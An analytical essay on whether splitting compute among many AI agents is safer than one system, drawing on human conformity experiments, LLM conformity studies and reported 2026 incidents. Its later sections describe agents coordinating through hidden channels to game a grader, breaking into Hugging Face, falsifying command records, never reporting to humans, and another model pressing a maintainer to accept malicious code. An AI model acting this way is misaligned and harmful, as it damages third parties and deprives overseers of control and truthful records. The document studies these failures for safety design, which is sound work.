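Groups can also make their members behave worse without violence or threats. A member that would judge correctly on its own may give way when all the others disagree. The argument for dividing the compute depends on the other members noticing and stopping one that goes wrong, so they could give way just when the developer most needed them to object.

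### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone answered wrongly less than 1% of the time. But each student sat in a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. The 123 students gave wrong answers in 37% of those rounds. About a quarter of them never went along with the group, while some did nearly every time.

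Asch also varied the size of the group. A single opponent had hardly any effect. Two opponents raised the share of wrong answers to 14% and three raised it to 32%, but further opponents added little.

When one other person gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many mistakes. Mistakes fell to 9% even when the one person who disagreed with the majority gave an answer that was further from the truth. When students could write their answers down privately, they went along with the majority only about 12.5% of the time.

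Psychologists distinguish between conforming because others' answers are taken as evidence about what is true (*informational influence*) and conforming to avoid standing out (*normative influence*). Asch's students conformed much less when they answered privately, so many of them probably knew the right answer and were reluctant to say it. An AI may not have that reluctance, unless it has learned to imitate it from human writing. But informational influence doesn't depend on human feelings, because anyone who is unsure has a reason to consider what others think.

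Asch's basic result has held up well. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task or a similar one. They found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and that it was generally higher in more collectivist countries. FORRT's teaching resource *Conformity* describes a close replication by Franzen and Mader (2023), in which participants in Switzerland conformed 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when they could earn money for right answers. So the amount of conformity depends on upbringing and incentives, which suggests that training could also change how much an AI conforms.

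### Refusing together

Social pressure can also make people behave better. Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, studied how companions affect someone under orders to do harm. The experimenter told a volunteer for a memory study to give another man an electric shock for every mistake, increasing the voltage in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The victim, an actor who felt nothing, protested more and more insistently. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

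In two versions, the volunteer sat with two companions who were also actors. In one, the first companion refused to go on after 150 volts and the second after 210. In the other, both obeyed throughout and disapproved if the volunteer tried to leave.

| Version | Volunteers who refused at some point | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| No companions | 14 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Two companions who refuse | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
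| Two companions who obey | 11 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The companions who refused influenced the volunteers far more than those who obeyed, who had almost no effect. Milgram concluded that a group can push people more easily in some directions than in others. He suggested that the people most open to pressure were already obeying the experimenter, so obedient companions had few others left to persuade. Most of the volunteers didn't want to hurt anyone. In another version, where people chose the voltage themselves, the highest shock they gave averaged only 82.5 volts.

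Some of Milgram's explanations for the effect could apply to AIs. The companions showed that refusing was possible and that nothing bad happened to those who refused. They also left the volunteer solely responsible for what came next. His suggestion that volunteers feared their companions' disapproval is less likely to apply. A model trained to follow instructions may be in a position like the volunteer's when it receives a harmful order. If it would prefer to refuse, seeing another member refuse might be enough for it to do so. Seeing a refusal could also encourage members to disobey a legitimate order, such as an instruction to shut down.

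Obedience was even more common when a companion pressed the switch and the volunteer had only a secondary task. The Dublin Review of Books reports that 37 of 40 people went along to the maximum voltage in this version, the highest rate in the project. Dividing harmful work may therefore make each person more willing to do a share of it. A developer who gives each AI a narrow job could create the same problem, since an AI that only schedules the work or checks the spelling never does anything that looks harmful by itself.

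Critics doubt that all of Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Still, Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* reports that the psychologist Jerry Burger found only slightly less obedience when he ran a milder version of the experiment in 2006.

### Lying together

Actors supplied the pressure in Asch's and Milgram's experiments. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie?*, instead let participants influence one another. Their 273 participants watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. In the group version, reporting a five earned €10, lower numbers earned less and a six earned nothing, so most people could gain by lying. The researchers knew which roll each person had seen, so they could identify every lie.

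Participants did the task alone and also in groups of three that could chat before each member entered a report. They lied much more in groups, and there were lies even in groups whose members had all been honest alone. The increase was about the same whether members earned money only if all three reports matched or each person's earnings depended only on their own report, which suggests that members were not lying mainly to help each other. The increase came mainly from the conversation. Members thought of more arguments for lying than for honesty, and after hearing them, people changed their view of what the rule about honesty required and how many others followed it.

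This mechanism is worrying for groups of AIs, because language models are good at producing arguments and respond to the text they read. However, whether a group makes its members more or less honest again depends on the situation. When other researchers changed the task so that lies took money from a charity, groups were no longer more dishonest than individuals and even reduced lying. Their members stopped speaking in favour of lying.

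In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined 123 versions of experiments on joint lying, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. They placed each group on a scale from 0%, an honest report, to 100%, the most profitable lie. Groups averaged 45% when they made a joint decision, 38% when members reported one after another, and 25% when members reported at the same time. These differences may partly reflect the different tasks. On average, groups lied, but by much less than they could have. They lied about 17 points less when it harmed someone other than the experimenters, and groups of three lied about as much as pairs.

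Leib and colleagues compared groups with one another, so their averages don't show whether groups lie more than individuals, although they cite several experiments that found they do. They also describe an experiment in which Gross and De Dreu first sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules. Everyone faced the same temptation, but pairs of rule-followers scored 16% on the scale and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41%, so who is in the group matters a great deal.

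### Whether language models give way

Researchers have since put language models in the position of Asch's students. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which required careful reasoning. Each model answered first alone and then after six other "participants", whose replies the researchers had written.

In one version, all six gave a wrong answer. In another, they gave a wrong answer after being right in earlier rounds, which might lead the model to trust them. In a third, they gave the right answer after being wrong in earlier rounds. The table gives the share of a model's originally right answers that became wrong. The numbers in the first column are parameter counts in billions.

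| Model | Others are wrong | Others were right, now wrong | Others were wrong, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 | 95% | 79% | 28% |
| Qwen2, 72 | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3, 8 | 61% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama 3, 70 | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 35% | 32% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 9% | 16% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 | 10% | 15% | 43% |
| Gemma 2, 27 | 40% | 28% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, size not public | 24% | 38% | 27% |

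Larger models usually resisted wrong answers better than smaller ones from the same family. If a developer divides a training budget among several smaller models, they may therefore be easier for one another to mislead. Copies of a large model would be harder to mislead, but they would share its faults.

The last column shows a different weakness, in which the models abandoned right answers because companions they had reason to distrust agreed with them. A misaligned member could exploit this by making bad arguments for a true warning, so that the others dismiss it. Some changes in all three columns may also be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

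Models did not reliably report their own conformity. When Weng and colleagues asked about cases where a model had changed its answer to follow the others, the larger Llama 3 model said it had been influenced in 63% of them, and the larger Qwen2 model in only 3%. People can also misjudge how much a group influences them. Of the 36 volunteers who refused to continue after Milgram's actors refused, 27 said they would have stopped anyway, but only 14 of the 40 volunteers tested without companions had stopped.

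Weng and colleagues also tried two remedies. Instructions that encouraged independent thinking helped both models. Asking the models to recheck their answers helped the Llama model considerably, but it raised the Qwen2 model's rate of following previously correct companions from 31% to 45%.

In October 2026, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models much newer than those: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model first filled a gap in a sentence 100 times in its own words. One such sentence was about a plain-looking soup that turned out to be surprisingly good. The model then chose between words, both alone and after seeing that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

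| The word that ten others picked | Average rise in how often the models chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word that the model often gave by itself | 49 points |
| A word it never gave, with nearly the same meaning as its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never gave, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

The last row is the closest to Asch's experiment, because a word with a very different meaning is usually a plainly worse answer. The group had almost no influence on the models in this case, whereas Asch's students often gave in. The first row is weak evidence of a fault, because there may be no right answer when several words fit, and following others does no harm. Larger groups had more influence only up to a point, as with Asch's students. Ten participants influenced the models hardly more than five did.

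Gradual pressure could be harder to resist. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own judgement through a series of small, plausible steps. As an invented example, suppose that a member would never accept a harmful plan outright, but four small changes would lead to it, and the member accepts each proposal half the time. If the others can propose each change up to five times, the member has a 97% chance of eventually accepting any given change (1 − 0.5^5) and an 88% chance of accepting all four (0.969^4). This assumes that the member treats every proposal separately and forgets where it started. A record of the original plan would make the whole change easier to notice.

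The rise also varied a lot among the newer models, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the first row of the table. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so this fits the earlier pattern of less capable models giving in to pressure more. But the two models come from different companies, and differences in training could explain the gap equally well.

### Groups that judge differently from their members

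A group can change its members' judgements even when they all start with the same view. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. The models were Llama 3.3, QwQ, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. Each model rated how acceptable the harm was from one to seven, first alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of itself. The copies talked for six rounds and tried to agree.

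All six models rated direct harm, such as pushing a person to their death to save five others, as more acceptable in groups than alone. This change did not appear when the harm was less direct, as when someone flips a switch. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about five for Gemma 3 and about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, for which the effect appeared only in groups of three. The groups had a six-round discussion and the single models did not, so longer consideration may account for part of the change.

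Whether the groups made worse judgments is debatable, because many philosophers think it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Human groups also become more accepting of such sacrifices. But Keshmirian and colleagues point to an earlier study in which this happened because people in groups paid more attention to the consequences. The groups of models instead gave less weight to moral rules in some cases, and in others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Giving less weight to rules is a particular concern for safety, because a rule against harming people is most useful when a group has convinced itself that the harm is worthwhile.

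Large populations can develop a shared bias too. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a game in which models meet in pairs, and each tries to name the same letter as its partner. Each model remembers only its own recent games, yet the whole population eventually settles on one letter. Some letters win more often than others, even when models show no preference between them before their first game, so the bias comes from how models respond to the games they play.

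For example, suppose 100 models are each equally likely to choose A or B at first. After failing to match a partner, a model that chose A switches 40% of the time, and one that chose B switches 60% of the time. If 25 pairs fail to match in the first round, 15 models switch to A and ten switch to B, so A leads by 55 to 45. The lead grows from round to round. A developer who asked each model for its first choice would have found nothing wrong, because no model favoured A at the start.

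A preference for one letter is harmless, but members could develop shared habits in the same way about how quickly to approve one another's work or which warnings to ignore. Testing members one at a time would miss these habits, just as it would have missed the change in the moral judgements.

### First movers, allies and private judgements

The first person to act can influence how everyone else acts. In the most common experiment that Leib and colleagues reviewed, one person rolls a die in private and reports the number. A partner sees the report, rolls another die and reports that number too. The pair earns money only if the numbers match, and higher matching numbers earn more. Honest pairs would match 17% of the time, but the second player reported a match 52% of the time.

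When the first player claimed a six in every round, 68% of partners claimed a match in every round, compared with 26% of the partners of other first players. Pairs that began with a six also lied about two and a half times as much overall as those that began with any other number. Both players lied more as the game went on. Leib therefore recommends detecting and acting on early signs of dishonesty. However, these figures may overstate the first player's influence. A match of two sixes pays the most, which gives the partner more reason to lie, and a person who lies in the first round would probably have continued anyway.

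The first member to vote can mislead the others, even if they care only about being right. Suppose nine AIs vote on whether an action is safe, and each one's own judgement is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If they vote in private, the majority is wrong 2% of the time.

Now suppose they vote aloud in turn, and each treats an earlier vote as being as reliable as its own judgement. Once one answer is two votes ahead, the next member has more reason to trust that lead than itself. It votes the same way, and so does everyone after it. Economists call this an *information cascade*. In a large group, the chance of a cascade towards the wrong answer is

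q² / (p² + q²) = 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 5.9%

where p is the chance that one member's judgement is right and q the chance that it is wrong. With 101 members, a private vote would practically never go wrong, but a spoken vote would still be wrong 5.9% of the time, because everyone after the first few adds nothing. The results for nine members are:

| | Majority wrong, private vote | Majority wrong, spoken vote |
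|---|---|---|
| No misaligned members | 2% | 6% |
| One misaligned member, which speaks last | 6% | 7% |
| One misaligned member, which speaks first | 6% | 25% |

The misaligned member always votes for the wrong answer, and the others don't know it is misaligned. If it votes first, the group is wrong a quarter of the time, even though eight of its nine members are honest and usually right. Real models may give less weight to earlier votes than these members do, particularly when the answer is obvious.

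Allies make it easier for members of a group to refuse. Suppose ten different AIs receive a harmful order and each has a 35% chance of refusing without any encouragement, the rate among Milgram's volunteers who had no companions. The chance that at least two refuse is 91%, and in Milgram's experiment, nearly everyone else refused after two people did. If the ten are copies that always act alike, the chance that any of them refuses is only 35%. Members with different faults are therefore useful even if most of them are easily led, as long as the others can see who refuses before the harm is done.

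Having an ally may not help models as reliably as it helps people. In the version of Weng and colleagues' experiment with distrusted companions, the larger Llama 3 model's error rate fell from 70% to 33% when three of the six other participants disagreed with the rest. But when the larger Qwen2 model had reason to trust its companions, a single dissenter raised its error rate from about 30% to 40%.

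Answering privately protects members from the influence of someone who behaves badly first only if they do it before the group talks. Kocher and colleagues' participants entered their reports separately after talking, and most of the harm came from the discussion. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, notes that people conform more when they have not yet committed to a different opinion. An AI that records its judgement before it reads the others' would at least leave evidence of any later change.

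Too much privacy can keep members who object from finding each other. If Milgram's volunteers had sat in separate rooms, none would have seen the others refuse. Members can have the protection of both privacy and allies if they first judge in private and then see all the judgements at once. That way no one speaks first, and anyone who objects can see who agrees.

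## What happened when AI agents were run in large numbers

The most direct evidence about large groups of AI agents comes from an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

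### How isolated agents became a group

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof. To measure its models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards its products have. It meant to keep the agents separate and off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

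On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used a software service shared by all the agents to leave a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the systems around them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agent that started the message board had a limited computing budget, so it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. METR's figures suggest a looser organisation than the one described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which calls the newcomer the "new boss" of a sprawling hierarchy. The newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received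 work that could be traced back to it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also made rules that gave each shared resource an owner and let any agent call for a pause or veto an action. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody replied.

The agents did all this to pass the test by cheating. In a summary of the investigation, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood says that the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to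 learn how it worked.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of agents with the same training relied on the same paper and failed to correct one wrong belief. The group was no better at this than a single agent, just as a vote among copies of a model is hardly better than one copy's answer.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

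METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, an agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it could never see how the grading was done. In a group, an agent about to submit could arrange for the others to receive information about the grading after its own run ended.

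In some of these experiments, an agent risked failing its own task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and seems to have given in after a recruiter argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent that first proposed the grading experiments withdrew minutes before its turn because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit.

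The volunteers often had little to lose, since many believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chance of each of 300 others by one percentage point. The group would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain three. An agent that values the others' success as much as its own will agree to run the experiment.

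That makes collusion harder for a developer to deter. In the earlier game of joining and reporting, each plotter lost ten points if the plan failed, because the developer shut that plotter down. The threat of shutdown does little to deter a plotter that will accept it to help the others.

By 13 July, however, the group still had no general way to fool the grader, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a more controlled test by Anthropic. Agents that coordinated found about as many software weaknesses as agents that worked independently on separate parts of the code, once Anthropic adjusted for the number of tokens used. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where agents can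 take many actions before the defenders respond and can combine what they find in different places.

The number of agents can matter even before they cooperate. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of discovering a way to contact the others, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will discover it (1 − 0.9999^20,000). After that, the others only have to read its messages. Similarly, in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found the first way to extract data from the company's servers, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it.

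### Many joined and none reported

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept investigating the company's systems with stolen credentials.

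In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It first asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as *social engineering* (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the plan was itself leading the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, and had found the first way in.

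No agent told a human. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

In the joining game, a single report is enough to stop a plan. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been 99.9% (1 − 0.99^700). That none did suggests that each agent's chance was far below 1%, or that the agents, being mostly copies, tended to make the same choice. Either would make such a group bad at policing itself. Some agents mentioned the lack of a simple channel for reporting, so providing one might have changed the result.

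### Whether the group made its members worse

Anderson argues that the swarm made the faults of individual agents worse, because agents treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. He also cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent running the same model.

But the agents on the message board were not a random sample. As Anderson acknowledges, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents had also misbehaved earlier, when working alone. In May, one with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the same software service to reach the internet.

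METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents did. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To reach the grader or learn how it worked | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
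| To explore, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To get the target program restarted | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had a reason related to their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. If the classifications are right (METR had no time to check them in detail), most agents joined because the group seemed to have found something useful. This resembles informational influence more than the wish to fit in that Asch observed. An agent working alone might have attacked Hugging Face for the same reasons, if it had thought of it and found a way.

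Training is another possible cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised their own channels, and training had then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of practice with an official collaboration tool. So the agents' readiness to work together did not come from their numbers alone, and models trained without such practice might have ignored the messages.

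Test conditions also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task, and found that the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. No experiment described so far has found nearly as large an effect from group size.

OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the message board. A developer who divides a budget among copies might therefore make each copy less likely to join such a board. But for risky experiments, recruiters sought the agents that were closest to running out of budget, so a small budget could make agents easier for recruiters to use.

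Anderson fears that groups like this will become more ambitious than their members. An agent whose aim needs more resources has more reason to recruit others, and persistent groups will tend to be the ones that survive attempts to remove them. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board in early July, while repairing the software service, and agents built a new one within days. So far the evidence for growing ambition is mixed, because the July group never pursued any goal beyond passing its test.

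### A swarm of strong copies

The attack is weaker evidence against dividing compute if the agents were not really many systems. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which may be "better viewed as having one single mind". Understanding AI describes the agents as mostly clones. On this view, the attack shows what one powerful model does with a lot of compute at run time, and the separate agents are a detail of how OpenAI ran it.

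The agents got in one another's way, which parts of a single mind presumably would not do. They overwrote one another's work. One accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action, after which several began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. But their disputes were about who should do what, and hardly ever about whether to cheat. This is what one would expect of copies, which can have different information but the same aims.

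Each member was also very capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The group therefore consisted of copies of a large system, whereas dividing a training budget would produce ten much weaker systems. If none of the members had been able to find a way into Hugging Face, sharing discoveries would have helped them much less.

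OpenAI did not run a single system with the same total compute on the same tasks, or a group of smaller models that together cost as much to train. Either could have behaved better or worse. The attack is strong evidence that copies of a capable model can collude on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about a group of small, different models.

### Misconduct on a smaller scale

An attack on outsiders doesn't require hundreds of agents. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported misconduct by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during cybersecurity tests. According to Anderson, the model pressed a volunteer who maintained publicly shared software to accept malicious code. Agents running Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other agents had created.

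Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of OpenAI's agents, but it still suggests that the tendency to use other agents isn't specific to one company's training. It also weakens the claim that a large swarm causes the danger, since the attempt on a real target happened without anything like the organisation behind the July attack. AISI's case doesn't isolate the effect of numbers either, because the agents had some contact with one another.

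People can also exploit the division of labour. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage. One part of the group's system broke the campaign into jobs that looked harmless, and other agents carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring missed the harm because no single job revealed it. Like Milgram's volunteers who had only a secondary task, each agent could contribute without doing anything that looked very wrong.

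### When agents objected to cheating

Some agents did try to stop others from cheating in a Google DeepMind study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures to prove and forbade them to trick the grader. The agents had an official message board, a shared library of knowledge and direct messages.

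Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat on conjectures that were hard to prove. One agent found a way to turn an unsolved conjecture into a *tautology*, a statement true by its form alone, so proving it revealed nothing about the original problem. The cheating immediately spread across the swarm through the library and direct messages.

As the cheating spread and fewer conjectures remained unsolved, a few agents began to oppose it without human prompting. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others in public and in private, organised boycotts, lodged formal complaints and proposed changes to the grader that would block the trick.

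The timing suggests a possible reason why DeepMind's agents objected to cheating and OpenAI's did not. Once a cheating agent had marked a conjecture as solved, it was no longer available for honest agents to prove, so the cheating may have hurt them. On OpenAI's message board, one agent's cheating did not hurt the rest, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. Brin's argument for rival AIs predicts this difference, because it relies on AIs that lose when another breaks the rules. But the two groups also had different models, tasks and training, any of which could explain the difference.

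The behavior of DeepMind's agents is the best evidence so far that members of a large group may notice misconduct and act against it without being told to. Stopping misconduct is harder, and here the cheating reached the whole swarm before the opposition formed. The Indian Express gives no figures for how many agents cheated or how much cheating the objectors prevented. People can discard a false proof afterwards, but they might not be able to undo an attack on a power grid.

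Giving agents different aims may make them less likely to collude, but it can also make them fight. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents working on the same software had slightly different instructions, such as which programming language to convert it to. They tried to shut one another down, and some used malware that copied itself.

The DeepMind paper concludes that the choice is now between groups of agents that form by accident through hidden channels and groups that people design and govern, rather than between one agent and many. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents became a group. The conclusion doesn't settle the matter for a developer who could still put the whole budget into one system, and the study didn't compare the 100 agents with such a system.

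### Whether a shared channel exposes wrongdoing

The DeepMind agents that objected to the cheating used the same channels that had spread it. A group that has to communicate may therefore have an advantage over one large system, because other agents and people can read the messages that contain its plans. OpenAI's agents also left a detailed account of what they did. METR's investigators could often trace a discovery from the agent that made it to those that used it, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

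However, the record did little to prevent the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in and six days after the agents' access ended.

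Reading the messages would also have taken people a very long time, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 records had only three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to read them all. METR's team instead used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents read them. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had misled it.

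The agents had also begun to falsify the records. METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a command appear to have produced a different result. These were all small, obvious tests, and the agents seem to have meant them for the grader. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. A group of agents that wanted to hide its conduct from people would have more reason to get better at falsifying records.

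One large system that reasons in writing would also leave a record, and investigators would have far less to search. A group's messages are still useful because its members write them for others to understand. But many of the messages on OpenAI's board were in a shorthand that the other agents understood at once and the investigators found hard to interpret.

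## Choosing and setting up a division

A developer deciding whether to divide a compute budget among several systems can save work by answering the questions in this order, because an early answer may make later ones unnecessary. The developer first names the harm, then asks whether one member could cause it alone, sets the least capability the task needs, and estimates how many faults the members would share. The remaining questions are how many members to have, how different to make them, who may talk to whom, and who can stop whom. Anyone judging a claim that many systems are safer than one can use the same list.

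### Naming the harm

A company that maintains hospital software might fear that its AI will hide a back door in a program, send patient records to an outside computer, or just make mistakes. A group of ten less capable systems could be less likely than one highly capable system to cause one of these harms and more likely to cause another. Naming the harm lets the company compare the two options for that harm, and list the steps needed to cause it and the permissions each step would use.

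If one member has all of those permissions, every extra member adds another chance of disaster. The company should then have very few members or take a permission away, for example by letting no member release a program without another's approval. Approvals make the harm more difficult to cause, but they slow down honest work. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a similar tension as the "leakage problem". A group of agents is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but any means of doing so can also let harm out.

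### Setting the least capability

The developer should next write down the worst performance it would accept, then train and test one small member before paying to train ten. If that member falls short of that level, the developer is relying on teamwork to make up the difference, and the evidence on teamwork is mixed.

A team often uses more compute than the single system it beats, which complicates the comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time and used less compute, because the debate began with the same five answers. Across the nine studies, teams that communicated were about four percentage points less accurate than comparison systems given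 extra attempts or an equal budget.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite on one widely used test. At similar compute, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and a design in which models combine one another's answers beat it by 2.7. Whichever method comes out ahead, differences this small won't make up for members that are far from capable enough.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proposes that a team has shown an advantage only if it beat a single system with at least as much compute. If a single system does as well with no more compute, the team gained nothing from its discussions. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) places the burden of proof on the multi-agent design, at least for agents that serve users.

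The type of work matters too. Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived colleagues with their own goals. This is encouraging for tasks that split into separate parts, but less so for having agents restrain one another, because an agent that has to question a colleague's aims must see it as more than a tool.

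### Choosing the members

To estimate shared faults, a developer can give all the members the same tasks and calculate the correlation between each pair's results. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) average this correlation over all pairs in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. The tasks should resemble the feared harm as closely as possible. For example, the hospital-software company could plant back doors in test programs and record which members miss the same ones. Members that miss different back doors may still share an aim.

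Shared faults also affect how many members are worth having. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of spending a fixed amount of compute at run time. Giving one agent x times as much compute multiplies its lead over random guessing by x^β, and having N times as many members multiplies the group's lead by N^s. Dividing the budget among N members therefore changes the lead by a factor of

N^(s − β)

If β is 0.3 and s is 0.4, ten members have 1.26 times the lead of one agent with the whole budget. If shared faults and garbled messages reduce s to 0.2, the ten have 0.79 times the single agent's lead. The formula applies while each agent is only slightly better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues have checked it only in simulations.

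For safety, a larger group has the advantage that a plot needing a fixed share of the members has to recruit more of them. Against this, someone has to watch every member, and discussion quickly becomes expensive. If K members each answer T times, reading the others' latest answers before every new round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the tokens they use would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

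separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With two rounds and r at 0.5, five members use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, and ten members use as many as 65.

Making the members different reduces their shared faults, but the developer then has more kinds of system to test and may have to include designs it trusts less. A compromise is to use similar members to do the work and different ones to check it. Anderson advises that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

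### Who may talk and who can stop whom

Members gain most from talking when they know different things, since messages can't add evidence that all of them already have. Talking can also do damage. In a simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each round of discussion corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the members start above

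a / (a + b)

If each round of discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, members' accuracy moves toward 75% over repeated rounds. Members that start at 80% drop to 78% after one round, while members that start at 60% improve. Discussion therefore helps weaker members more, and strong members may do better if they vote without it.

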